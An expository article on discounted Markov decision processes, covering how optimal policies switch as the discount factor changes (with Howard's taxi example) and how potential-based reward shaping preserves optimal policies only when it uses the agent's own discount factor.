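*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) states that the values of γ from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals. Inside each interval, the set of optimal policies stays the same, and each state's optimal value is a single ratio of polynomials in γ. Some policy therefore stays optimal for every γ between the last switching point and 1.

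The result is much older than their paper. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, credit it to Blackwell's 1962 article and to Smallwood. Smallwood's *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966) gave a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies tie, and then for mapping which policy is optimal over a range of γ. He developed it because people often don't know the right discount factor precisely.

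The argument fails if the agent has infinitely many actions. The owner of the fish stock could leave any number of fish in the water, and the best number rose gradually with γ. Above the extinction threshold, the optimal policy was therefore different at every γ.

### A taxi driver in three towns

A standard example comes from Howard's 1960 book. A taxi driver serves three towns, A, B and C. After dropping off a passenger, the driver can cruise the streets looking for the next one or wait at the nearest taxi stand. The choice affects both the expected profit on the next trip, in dollars, and where that trip is likely to end. Hordijk and colleagues use these figures:

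| Town and action | Expected profit | Trip ends in A | Trip ends in B | Trip ends in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cruise | 8 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A, stand | 2.75 | 6.25% | 75% | 18.75% |
| B, cruise | 16 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B, stand | 15 | 6.25% | 87.5% | 6.25% |
| C, cruise | 7 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| C, stand | 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |

One step is one trip, so γ is the weight of a dollar earned on the next trip. With two actions in each of three towns, there are eight policies. Hordijk and colleagues find that four of them are each optimal over some range of γ. The last column below is the long-run share of trips that start in B, which follows from the transition probabilities.

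| γ | Town A | Town B | Town C | Trips that start in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise | 20% |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | stand | cruise | 67% |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | stand | stand | 79% |
| 0.79 to 1 | stand | stand | stand | 86% |

In every town, cruising earns more on the next trip, but waiting at the stand makes that trip more likely to end in B, where profits are about twice as high as elsewhere. Waiting costs the driver $1 in B, $3 in C and $5.25 in A. In B, it raises the chance that the next trip ends in B from 0 to 87.5%. In A and C, it raises that chance from 25% to 75%. As the discount factor rises, the driver switches to the stand first in B, where waiting costs least and raises that chance most. The driver switches in C before A because waiting costs less in C for the same increase.

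The first switching point is easy to calculate. If the driver cruises everywhere, choosing the stand once in B changes the return by

−1 + (7γ/8) · d

where d is the value of being in B minus the average value of being in A or C. The 7/8 is the increase in the chance of ending in B. The Bellman equations for cruising everywhere give d = 34/(4 + γ). Setting the change to zero then gives 230γ = 32, so the switching point is γ = 16/115, or about 0.139. At that γ, being in B is worth about $8.21 more than being elsewhere. Seven eighths of that, one trip later, is worth exactly the $1 the driver gives up.

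The second and third calculations have the same form as the first, but the second starts from a policy that already uses the stand in B, and the third from one that also uses it in C. The second switching point solves 95γ² − 416γ + 192 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.524. The third solves 91γ² + 1632γ − 1344 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.789.

Three switching points are far fewer than the general argument allows. Eight policies form 28 pairs, and each pair could tie as many as four times from each of three starting towns, for at most 336 ties. Most of the ties that do occur are between policies that are both worse than a third, so they don't affect which policy is optimal.

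Howard's original problem also lets the driver wait for a radio call in A or C. *MDP*, a set of lecture slides (Bricker, 2001), includes this third action and solves the problem at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The optimal policy is still to use the stand in every town, as in the table. The radio call isn't optimal at any γ, because in both towns it brings less profit than cruising and is less likely to lead to B.

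Bricker also points out that trips take different amounts of time. With his figures for waiting and driving, a trip from A takes about 41 minutes if the driver waits at the stand and 32.5 minutes if the driver cruises. Using the stand in A gives the highest average profit per trip, but cruising there gives a slightly higher average profit per minute, 35.9 cents compared with 35.8. A very patient driver's best choice in A therefore depends on whether a step is a trip or a minute.

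### Finding the points without comparing every pair

Hordijk and colleagues start at γ = 0, where the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. For each action that this policy doesn't use, they calculate how much the agent would lose by taking it once and then going back to the policy. The policy is optimal as long as none of these losses is negative, so they don't need to compare all the policies.

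Each loss is a ratio of polynomials, so Hordijk and colleagues can follow it as γ rises. The first γ at which an action's loss reaches zero is a switching point. They then put that action into the policy, recalculate the losses and continue toward γ = 1. In the taxi problem, the loss of the stand reaches zero first in B, then in C, then in A.

This is a version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The simplex method normally works with a table of numbers, but here each entry is a ratio of polynomials in the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). To find where an entry reaches zero, Hordijk and colleagues use Sturm's theorem, which counts the roots of a polynomial in a given interval. They keep halving the interval until they have located the root precisely enough.

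The tables soon become large. Another of Howard's problems, about when to replace a car, has 40 states and 800 combinations of state and action. Its table would have 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. In 1985, Hordijk and colleagues presumed that a mainframe could handle it, but they recommended using the special structure of such a problem instead.

### More patience can push either way

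The taxi driver moves from cruising to the stand once in each town and never goes back. In other problems, raising γ can change a choice and raising it further can change it back. Suppose a project costs 4 points now, brings 13 points one step later and costs 10 points a step after that. Doing nothing is worth 0. The project's return is

−4 + 13γ − 10γ² = (2γ − 1)(4 − 5γ)

This is positive only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8:

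| γ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the project | −0.4 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.4 |

As in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 50 and −50, the middle reward counts for too little when γ is low, and the final loss counts for too much when γ is high. Without discounting, the project loses 1 point overall.

Descartes's rule of signs limits how many values of γ can make a project tie with doing nothing. A polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, and here the coefficients are the project's rewards in order. An ordinary investment, with costs first and benefits afterward, has one sign change, so it ties with doing nothing at no more than one γ. The sequence −4, 13, −10 has two sign changes, which allows two ties.

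With longer sequences, the optimal policy can alternate arbitrarily many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen values of γ between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the optimal policy alternates between two policies, switching at exactly those values. The MDP is deterministic and needs only two more states than it has switching points.

In their example, the agent can take 1 point at once and stop, or start a sequence of five rewards. They choose the five rewards so that the two options tie at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and so that the sequence is worth 0.9 at γ = 0. This is the same as fitting a polynomial through five points, and the solution is

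return of the sequence = 1 − 2.604(γ − 0.2)(γ − 0.4)(γ − 0.6)(γ − 0.8)

Multiplying this out gives rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Taking the single point is optimal when γ is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.8. The sequence is optimal when γ is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8.

The construction proves that many switches are possible, but it doesn't show that they matter much. Between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, an agent that chose the worse option would lose at most about 0.004 points of return, even though one of the individual rewards is larger than 5.

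Two returns can also touch without crossing. In another of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent has three options:

- 1 point at once;
- nothing at first, then 6 points, then a loss of 8;
- nothing at first, then 8/3 points, then a loss of 16/9.

The second option is best between γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, and the first is best almost everywhere else. The third option's return rises to exactly 1 at γ = 0.75 and then falls, so it ties with the first option only at that value. The tie changes the set of optimal policies, so 0.75 counts as a switching point. But taking the 1 point is optimal at 0.75 and just to either side of it.

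### When patience pushes in one direction

Economists often want to know whether a decision rises or falls with patience. Light (2020), in *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes*, gives conditions under which it can only rise. They apply to problems in which both states and actions have a natural order from low to high, such as the size of a firm's capital and the amount it invests. Apart from a technical condition on how the available actions vary between states, Light requires the following:

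- Rewards are higher in higher states, and moving to a higher action gains more reward, or costs less, in a higher state.
- A higher state or a higher action makes higher next states more likely, and each strengthens the effect of the other.
- Every action available in a lower state is also available in a higher one.

Under these conditions, raising γ never lowers the optimal action in any state (or the highest optimal action, if there are several). A higher action may reduce the reward now, but it can only improve the future, and a higher γ gives the future more weight.

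Light also proves that as the discount factor rises, the expected action at every later step rises or stays the same. This doesn't follow from the first result alone, because agents with different discount factors end up in different states. A more patient agent could take a higher action in each state but spend more time in states where the optimal action is low. The conditions rule this out, because higher actions lead to higher states, where the optimal action is also higher.

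One of Light's applications is a monopolist whose customers compare today's price with a reference price, the price they have come to expect. A higher price today reduces sales now but raises the reference price, which increases demand later. Suppose demand is 10 − 2a + s, where a is the price and s is the reference price, and the next reference price is the average of a and s. If s is 5, a firm that ignores the future charges 3.75. A firm that will sell for two periods, with γ = 0.9, charges about 4.16 in the first. Light shows that more patient firms also charge more in the general version, which has an infinite horizon and customers whose memory varies at random.

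The project with rewards of −4, 13 and −10 doesn't meet these conditions. Right after losing the 4 points, the agent is in a better position than if it had done nothing, because its next reward is 13. One step later it is in a worse position, because its next reward is −10. So a better state leads to a worse one, which violates the second condition.

The taxi problem doesn't meet them either. B would have to be the highest state, because it is the most profitable town under either action. But a driver who cruises in A gets a trip to B a quarter of the time, while one who cruises in B never does. The driver's choices still move in one direction, so Light's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

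Nan Jiang and colleagues proved a different one-way result in 2015. They fixed the rewards and γ, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and asked which policies could be optimal. At γ = 0, transitions don't matter, so if each state has a single most rewarding action, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, the set of possible optimal policies can grow but never loses a policy.

To see why, suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 under some transition probabilities. The same policy is optimal at γ = 0.8 if, on each step, the agent has a 37.5% chance of going to one fixed state whatever it does, and the old probabilities apply otherwise. The agent can then influence the next state only 62.5% of the time, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so its choices have the same effect on its return as before.

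In the taxi problem, this kind of reasoning gives a limit that holds for any transition probabilities. The driver can always earn at least $7 per trip and never more than $16. Choosing the stand in A can therefore raise later profits by at most $9 per trip, and it costs $5.25 now. By the investment rule, it can't be optimal if γ is below 5.25/(5.25 + 9), or about 0.368. With the actual probabilities, the switching point is 0.789.

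This result is consistent with the example of the project that is worthwhile only for moderately patient agents. With fixed transitions, a policy can stop being optimal as γ rises. The theorem implies only that some other transitions would make it optimal again. Jiang and colleagues studied agents that must estimate the transitions from limited data. They argued that such an agent may do better by planning with a γ lower than the true one, because it then chooses from fewer policies and so has fewer ways to make a mistake.

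### When γ makes no difference

In some MDPs, the optimal policy is the same at every γ. Feinberg and He show that this happens if, at some γ, every state has the same optimal value.

If all states are equally valuable, it doesn't matter where the agent goes next, so the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. That highest reward must be the same number, R, in every state. An agent that always takes such an action receives R on every step, and no policy can do better at any γ because no action has a reward above R. The optimal value of every state is therefore R/(1 − γ). Feinberg and He prove that the whole set of optimal policies stays the same as γ changes, so there are no switching points.

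This condition is easy to check at γ = 0, where the optimal value of a state is its highest immediate reward. If that reward is the same in every state, γ never affects which policy is optimal. In the taxi problem, the highest immediate rewards are $8, $16 and $7, so the optimal policy could depend on γ, and it does change as γ rises.

The condition isn't necessary. If an agent's actions affect its rewards but not where it goes next, it should always take the highest immediate reward, even if some states are worth more than others. But the theorem implies that at least two states have different optimal values at any switching point.

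### Behavior jumps, but the optimal value doesn't

At γ = 0.139, the taxi driver's best policy changes from cruising everywhere to using the stand in B. The long-run share of trips that start in B jumps from 20% to 67%, but the driver's expected return from B is about $17.26 under both policies. The optimal value follows the first policy's curve up to the switching point and the second's after it, so it is continuous there but its slope changes abruptly.

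Only the agent's own return has to change continuously as γ rises. When the driver's γ passes 0.139, the long-run share of trips that start in town A falls from 40% to 17%, so someone there who needs a taxi would find service much worse.

Feinberg and He give a limit on how quickly the optimal value can change. If γ changes from α to β, the optimal value of any state changes by at most

|β − α| / (1 − max(α, β)) · M

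where M is the largest absolute value of any state under an optimal policy, measured at α or at β, whichever gives the smaller number. No smaller limit would work in general. If every reward is 1, the value rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 20 at γ = 0.95, a change of 10, and the formula also gives 0.05/0.05 × 10 = 10.

This makes it possible to bound the loss from planning with a slightly wrong γ. Suppose an agent follows a policy that is optimal at α, but the correct discount factor is β. At α, the policy's return equals the optimal value. Feinberg and He prove that the same kind of bound applies to a fixed policy's return as to the optimal value. Moving γ from α to β therefore changes each by at most the amount in the formula, so at β they differ by at most twice that amount.

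A further step gives a smaller limit. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the difference between two policies' returns. It is therefore possible to choose a constant that centers the optimal values at α around zero, so that M becomes half the gap between the best state and the worst one. The loss is then at most

|β − α| / (1 − max(α, β)) · (highest value − lowest value)

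with both values measured at α. If all states have the same optimal value, this limit is zero, which agrees with the result that γ doesn't matter in that case.

Suppose the correct γ for the taxi driver is 0.80, but the driver plans with 0.78. The switching point at 0.789 lies between them, so the driver cruises in A instead of going to the stand. At γ = 0.78, the highest value is about $62.5, in B, and the lowest is about $49.2, in A. By the formula, the loss is at most 0.1 times the $13.3 difference, or about $1.33. The actual loss for a driver starting in A is about $0.16 out of a possible $55.08, or 0.3%.

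The loss from using the old policy grows as γ moves away from the switching point. In Bricker's calculation at γ = 0.833, the policy that cruises only in A returns $67.68 from that town, which is $0.69, or about 1%, less than the optimal policy's $68.37.

A small error in γ can greatly reduce the total reward when γ is close to 1, because 1 − max(α, β) is then very small. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a two-state example in which an agent can stay where it is and receive 0, or lose 1 point to move to a state that gives a small reward ε on every later step. The optimal choice changes from staying to moving at γ = 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.005, it is about 0.995.

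Suppose the agent plans with γ = 0.99 when the correct value is 0.999. At 0.99, moving has a return of 0.495 − 1 = −0.505, so the agent stays and earns 0. At 0.999, moving has a return of 4.995 − 1 = 3.995, so staying loses 3.995. The formula gives an upper bound of 4.5 on the loss, slightly above the actual value. The two discount factors differ by only 0.009, but the effective horizon is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

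## Why must reward shaping use the agent's own discount factor?

Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. It is most useful when the task's own rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any useful feedback, and small rewards along the way can guide it.

The extra rewards can also change which behavior is optimal. In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

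Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turns this into a row of four states that leads to a goal. The final move earns 100 points and every other move loses 1. Suppose the designer adds 3 points to each forward move before the last. Each of those moves now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so a round trip earns 1 point. Klassen's version has no discounting, so the agent can earn any amount by going back and forth. With discounting, an agent next to the goal should finish if γ is below about 0.995 and go back and forth forever if γ is higher.

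Subtracting 3 points for each backward move solves the problem, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this idea general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

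F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding this extra reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. A misleading Φ can still slow down learning.

To see why, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add this much to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second term contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way, and so does every later one. After N steps, all that is left is

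γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same.

In the proof, the γ inside the first bracket comes from the designer's formula, and the γ in front of the second bracket comes from the agent's return. The potentials cancel only if the two are equal.

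### What "necessary" means

Ng and his coauthors also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. For any other shaping reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, there is some environment in which adding it changes the optimal policy, though it may leave the optimal policy unchanged in others.

For example, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that a shaping reward equal to the ordinary reward is harmless. It doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even though the shaping reward isn't potential-based in general. The same shaping reward could change the optimal policy in another task with different ordinary rewards.

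Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the original proof relied on environments built as counterexamples. A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom. In an endless task, for instance, any shaping reward is safe if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. Without those probabilities, the designer can't check this condition, so they need the potential-based form for a guarantee.

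### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

If an episode ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, each one step away from a state of potential 0. The first is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. The second is worth 0 points and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. Without shaping, the first is better at every γ.

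Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero solves the problem. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end, which cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but that fails because the potential of the state before the end then remains in the return.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential C works only without discounting. At γ = 1, it adds C to every episode that ends. At γ = 0.9 and C = 100, it adds 90 points to a one-step episode but only about 35 to a ten-step episode, so the agent has an extra reason to finish early. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless there because γ is 1.

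With several agents, a nonzero terminal potential can create a new equilibrium. In a two-agent coordination game that Grześ analyzes, giving a large enough potential to a final state worth −10 makes it an equilibrium for both agents to go there.

Training programs often cut episodes off at a time limit. Grześ recommends setting the potential of the last state to zero in this case too, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the usual potential at its limit of 324 steps. With the paper's γ of 0.99, the leftover potential has a weight of only about 0.04, so the error is small, but at γ = 0.999 the weight would be 0.72.

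### Shaping with the wrong γ

Suppose the designer computes the shaping reward with a discount factor γₛ, but the agent discounts by γ. The shaping reward can be split into two parts:

γₛΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γₛ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for this agent and doesn't affect its optimal policy. The rest is an extra reward on every step, proportional to the potential of the next state. The agent gains by spending time in high-potential states if γₛ is higher than γ, and by avoiding them if γₛ is lower.

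This mismatch is easy to create by accident. A designer may write the shaping reward into the environment with γₛ = 0.99 and later try other values of γ for the agent. Changing the step length also creates the mismatch if the designer adjusts the agent's γ but forgets to adjust γₛ.

Consider an agent beside a goal worth R, in a state with potential Φ. It can finish or wait where it is, and the goal has a potential of zero. Finishing is worth R − Φ. Waiting earns γₛΦ − Φ on each step, which has a return of −(1 − γₛ)Φ/(1 − γ) if the agent waits forever. Finishing is therefore better only if

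R > Φ(γₛ − γ)/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the return from collecting the leftover bonus forever. With Φ = 100 and γₛ = 0.99, the results are:

| Agent's γ | Leftover bonus per step | Agent finishes if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | −0.9 | −900 |

Without shaping, the agent should finish at any γ if the goal's reward R is positive and wait if R is negative. With γ = 0.9 and R = 50, the shaped agent values finishing at −50 and waiting at −10, so it waits forever even though the goal is worth reaching. With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth −1,000, so the shaped agent would finish even if R were −800.

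A mismatch between the shaping discount factor and the agent's own can also create a switching point in a task that had none. For a goal worth 50, the shaped agent waits if γ is below 0.98 and finishes if it is above.

Negative potentials reverse these errors. If the agent's state has a potential of −100, the three thresholds become −90, 0 and 900. The agent with γ = 0.9 now finishes even when the goal carries a penalty of less than 90 points, and the one with γ = 0.999 avoids a goal worth less than 900 points.

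Even a small mismatch can matter when γ is close to 1, because the agent collects the leftover bonus over a long horizon. If γₛ is 0.991 and γ is 0.99, the bonus is worth up to 10% of the potential. The limit is the same if γₛ is 0.9991 and γ is 0.999, although the gap is ten times smaller.

In an endless task where any state can follow any other, solving for another potential that would produce the leftover bonus shows that one exists only if Φ is the same in every state. A useful Φ must differ between states, so by the necessity result, mismatched shaping with it is unsafe in some environment.

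### Rewarding progress

Rewarding the agent for progress itself, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is the same as setting γₛ = 1, so it is correct only for an agent that doesn't discount. Any other agent receives a leftover bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step.

In the example above, the agent next to the goal now finishes only if R is above Φ, at any γ below 1. Waiting leaves the potential unchanged, so it earns 0. Finishing lowers the potential from Φ to zero, so it earns R − Φ.

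Leaving the goal's potential high removes this particular obstacle, but progress rewards have another flaw. Suppose the agent goes back and forth between a state with potential 0 and one with potential Φ, starting from the lower one. It earns Φ, −Φ, Φ, −Φ and so on, with a return of

Φ − γΦ + γ²Φ − γ³Φ + … = Φ/(1 + γ)

The shaping rewards from each round trip sum to zero without discounting, but with discounting the total is positive because the gain comes one step before the loss. With Φ = 100, moving back and forth forever returns 52.6 at γ = 0.9 and 50.3 at γ = 0.99. If the agent could end the episode from the lower state for 40 points, it should keep moving back and forth instead. An agent that can stay in the higher state does even better, since it keeps all 100 points.

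With correct shaping, the moving agent receives γΦ, then −Φ, then γΦ again. Each −Φ comes one step after a γΦ, so it is discounted by an extra factor of γ and exactly cancels that gain, which makes the total zero.

Rewarding progress while ignoring moves in the other direction is worse, as in the bicycle example. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a bonus in nine-by-nine grids, where the task itself gives at most 1 point for reaching the goal. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent can go back and forth between two neighboring cells in six actions, including turns, and gain about 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0 points at γ = 0.99, but would be worth only about 0.25 at γ = 0.9. In 20 training runs at γ = 0.99, no agent learned the task.

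The same issue arises in recent work on robots and language models. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a model that estimates how much of a manipulation task a robot has completed. The researchers found that simply rewarding the increase in that estimate was misaligned with the task, so they used γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. They listed consistency with the agent's discounting as a requirement.

Rewards written by a language model don't meet that requirement automatically. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards don't enforce the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. It adds that an agent can't accumulate a one-time milestone bonus by repeating the milestone, but the bonus can still change which path is best.

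### A constant potential

The simplest potential is a constant k in every state except the terminal ones, where it is zero. It carries no information about where to go, but it shows how to make a living reward harmless.

The constant potential k gives a shaping reward of γk − k, or −(1 − γ)k, on each ordinary step, which acts as a living reward. On the step that ends the episode, the shaping reward is −k. By the theorem, these rewards together add −k to every policy's return, however long the episode lasts.

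Now choose k so that the living reward is r. This requires k = −r/(1 − γ), so the final step must pay r/(1 − γ). A living reward is neutral only if ending the episode brings this payment, which replaces the living reward on the last step. For r = 1, the payment is:

| γ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral final payment | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

As in the earlier choice between staying and leaving, this is the payment at which the two are worth the same.

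Shaping rewards that leave the optimal behavior unchanged at one γ can change it at another. Adding a reward of 1 per step and a final reward of 10 does not affect which behavior is optimal at γ = 0.9, but it gives an agent with a higher γ an extra reason to prolong the episode and an agent with a lower γ an extra reason to end it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same equivalence to correct an earlier result. Hao Sun and colleagues had proposed adding a constant to every reward to encourage or discourage exploration. Müller and Kudenko point out that this is shaping with a constant potential but without the final adjustment, so it can change the optimal policy in tasks that end.

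### Why correct shaping can punish progress

Even with the right γ, a step toward the goal can have a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to 100.5 earns

0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505

The potential rose by 0.5, but discounting took away 1% of the new potential, about 1 point. For a positive potential Φ, a step's shaping reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)Φ/γ. At Φ = 100, the required rise is about 11.1 at γ = 0.9, 1.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999.

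Negative potentials have the opposite problem. At −100, standing still earns 1 point, and even a small step away from the goal earns something:

| Change in potential | Reward starting from 100 | Reward starting from −100 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.505 | 1.495 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1.495 | 0.505 |

The order is correct in both columns, and each row differs from the next by the same amount. An agent that compares all its options will therefore choose the step toward the goal. But a learning agent doesn't know all its options at first. If it has tried only one action and received a negative reward, it may avoid that action even though the others are worse.

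Correct moves can receive a negative shaping reward over a large part of a task. Müller and Kudenko used a 25-by-25 grid in which the agent starts 48 moves from the goal, with γ = 0.95. If the potential rose evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each correct move would raise it by 1/48, or about 0.021. The shaping reward for correct moves would then be negative wherever the potential was above about 0.4, which is most of the route.

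Müller and Kudenko avoided this by making the potential grow exponentially. If each move multiplies the potential by a fixed factor above 1/γ, the shaping reward is positive however high the potential already is. They used 32 raised to the power of the original potential, so each correct move multiplies the new potential by about 1.075. This is enough at γ = 0.95, where the factor has to be above 1.053. At γ = 0.9, it would have to be above 1.111, so every correct move before the last would again have a negative shaping reward.

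The zero potential at terminal states can also mislead a learning agent. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, stepping into lava ends the episode with no ordinary reward. Because the potentials they use are negative, the jump to zero gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns only about 0.12. Falling into lava still isn't optimal, because the discounted shaping total is the same for every episode that ends. But agents shaped with the straight-line distance died in lava more than twice as often early in training.

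### Shifting the potential

Adding the same number to all nonterminal potentials doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can change whether an agent finds an optimal policy in a reasonable time.

Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result helps explain this. For Q-learning with a table of estimates, shaping with Φ is equivalent to removing the shaping and adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for each state s (summarized in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that usually picks the action with the highest estimate behaves the same in both cases. Raising all the potentials by 10 is therefore like starting with estimates 10 points higher.

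Müller and Kudenko worked out which shift helps most. Suppose every estimate starts at the same value Q. When the agent first tries an action, the estimate for that action moves toward the reward plus γQ, so it rises only if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q. Ideally, the reward would be above this level for steps that raise the potential and below it for all other steps.

To get closer to this, they subtract b/(1 − γ) from every nonterminal potential, which adds b to the shaping reward on every step that doesn't end the episode. If the task's ordinary reward is r on each step, the recommended choice is

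b = (1 − γ)Q − r

They first tested this in the 25-by-25 grid with initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only ordinary reward was 1 point at the goal, the recommended shifts were b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05, respectively. Agents learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched their initial estimate, and a mismatch of 0.05 points per step was enough to stop them.

When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the recommended shifts were close to 1. Again, only the recommended shift led to the optimal route, but the results varied widely between runs. At γ = 0.95, a shift of b = 1 lowers every nonterminal potential by 20, which adds 20 points to the reward for the step that ends an episode. The researchers also set the potential to zero when an episode reached the time limit. Some agents kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time, because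 they had received a large reward there.

Müller and Kudenko then trained neural networks on two standard tasks with γ = 0.99, using ten runs for each setting:

- In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced. With b at or below 0, shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones and reached better policies. With b above 0, they hardly learned to balance the pole at all.
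- In Mountain Car, which Knox and Stone also used, each step costs 1 point until the car reaches its goal. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to agents that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value the formula suggests if the initial estimates are near zero, gave the best results.

At γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 adds 100 points to the last step. An episode of Cart Pole usually ends because the agent has failed, whereas in Mountain Car ending the episode is the aim. This may explain why positive shifts did so badly in Cart Pole. The same shift would add only 10 points at γ = 0.9, so a designer who changes γ also has to reconsider the shift.

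Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a case in which shifting didn't help. They trained agents with PPO at γ = 0.99, in 160 runs across two kinds of grid. The agents could see only an area of seven by seven or five by five cells in front of them. In the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles than with no shaping, while a potential based on straight-line distance made no clear difference.

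In the other grid, which had a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. One possible cause was the small reward that negative potentials give for standing still. An agent that stayed at the start for all 324 steps would collect 3.24 points in undiscounted shaping rewards, compared with about 0.1 during a successful 20-step episode. Raising all the nonterminal potentials by 1 turned this reward into a small penalty, but some agents still got stuck, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

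### Potentials that change during training

The potentials also cancel if the designer changes them during training, as long as each potential has the same value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved this in 2012 for shaping rewards of the form

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in use at step k. The agent enters s′ under Φₖ₊₁ and leaves it one step later under the same Φₖ₊₁, so the two terms cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

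Using different versions of the potential leaves an error much like the one from using the wrong γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent enters a state whose potential is 100. If the designer raises the potential to 110 before the agent leaves, the agent gains 99 points on entering and loses 110 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 × 110 = 108.9. Visiting the state therefore leaves the agent 9.9 points worse off.

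This mistake is easier to make when an agent learns repeatedly from stored steps, as many do. Bahrpeyma distinguishes updating a stored step's shaping reward by recomputing only the next state's potential, which breaks the cancellation, from recomputing both potentials with the current Φ. The second method gives ordinary, correct shaping for that Φ, but the agent's rewards then change whenever Φ does. The theorem doesn't cover how well an agent with a neural network will handle those changes.

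### Shaping rewards that depend on actions

A designer who wants to recommend actions as well as states can give each action its own potential Φ(s, a). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back to each action's value when it chooses. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and their potentials are 5 and 0. Shaping changes their values to 5 and 9, so the agent would pick the worse action unless it added the potentials back.

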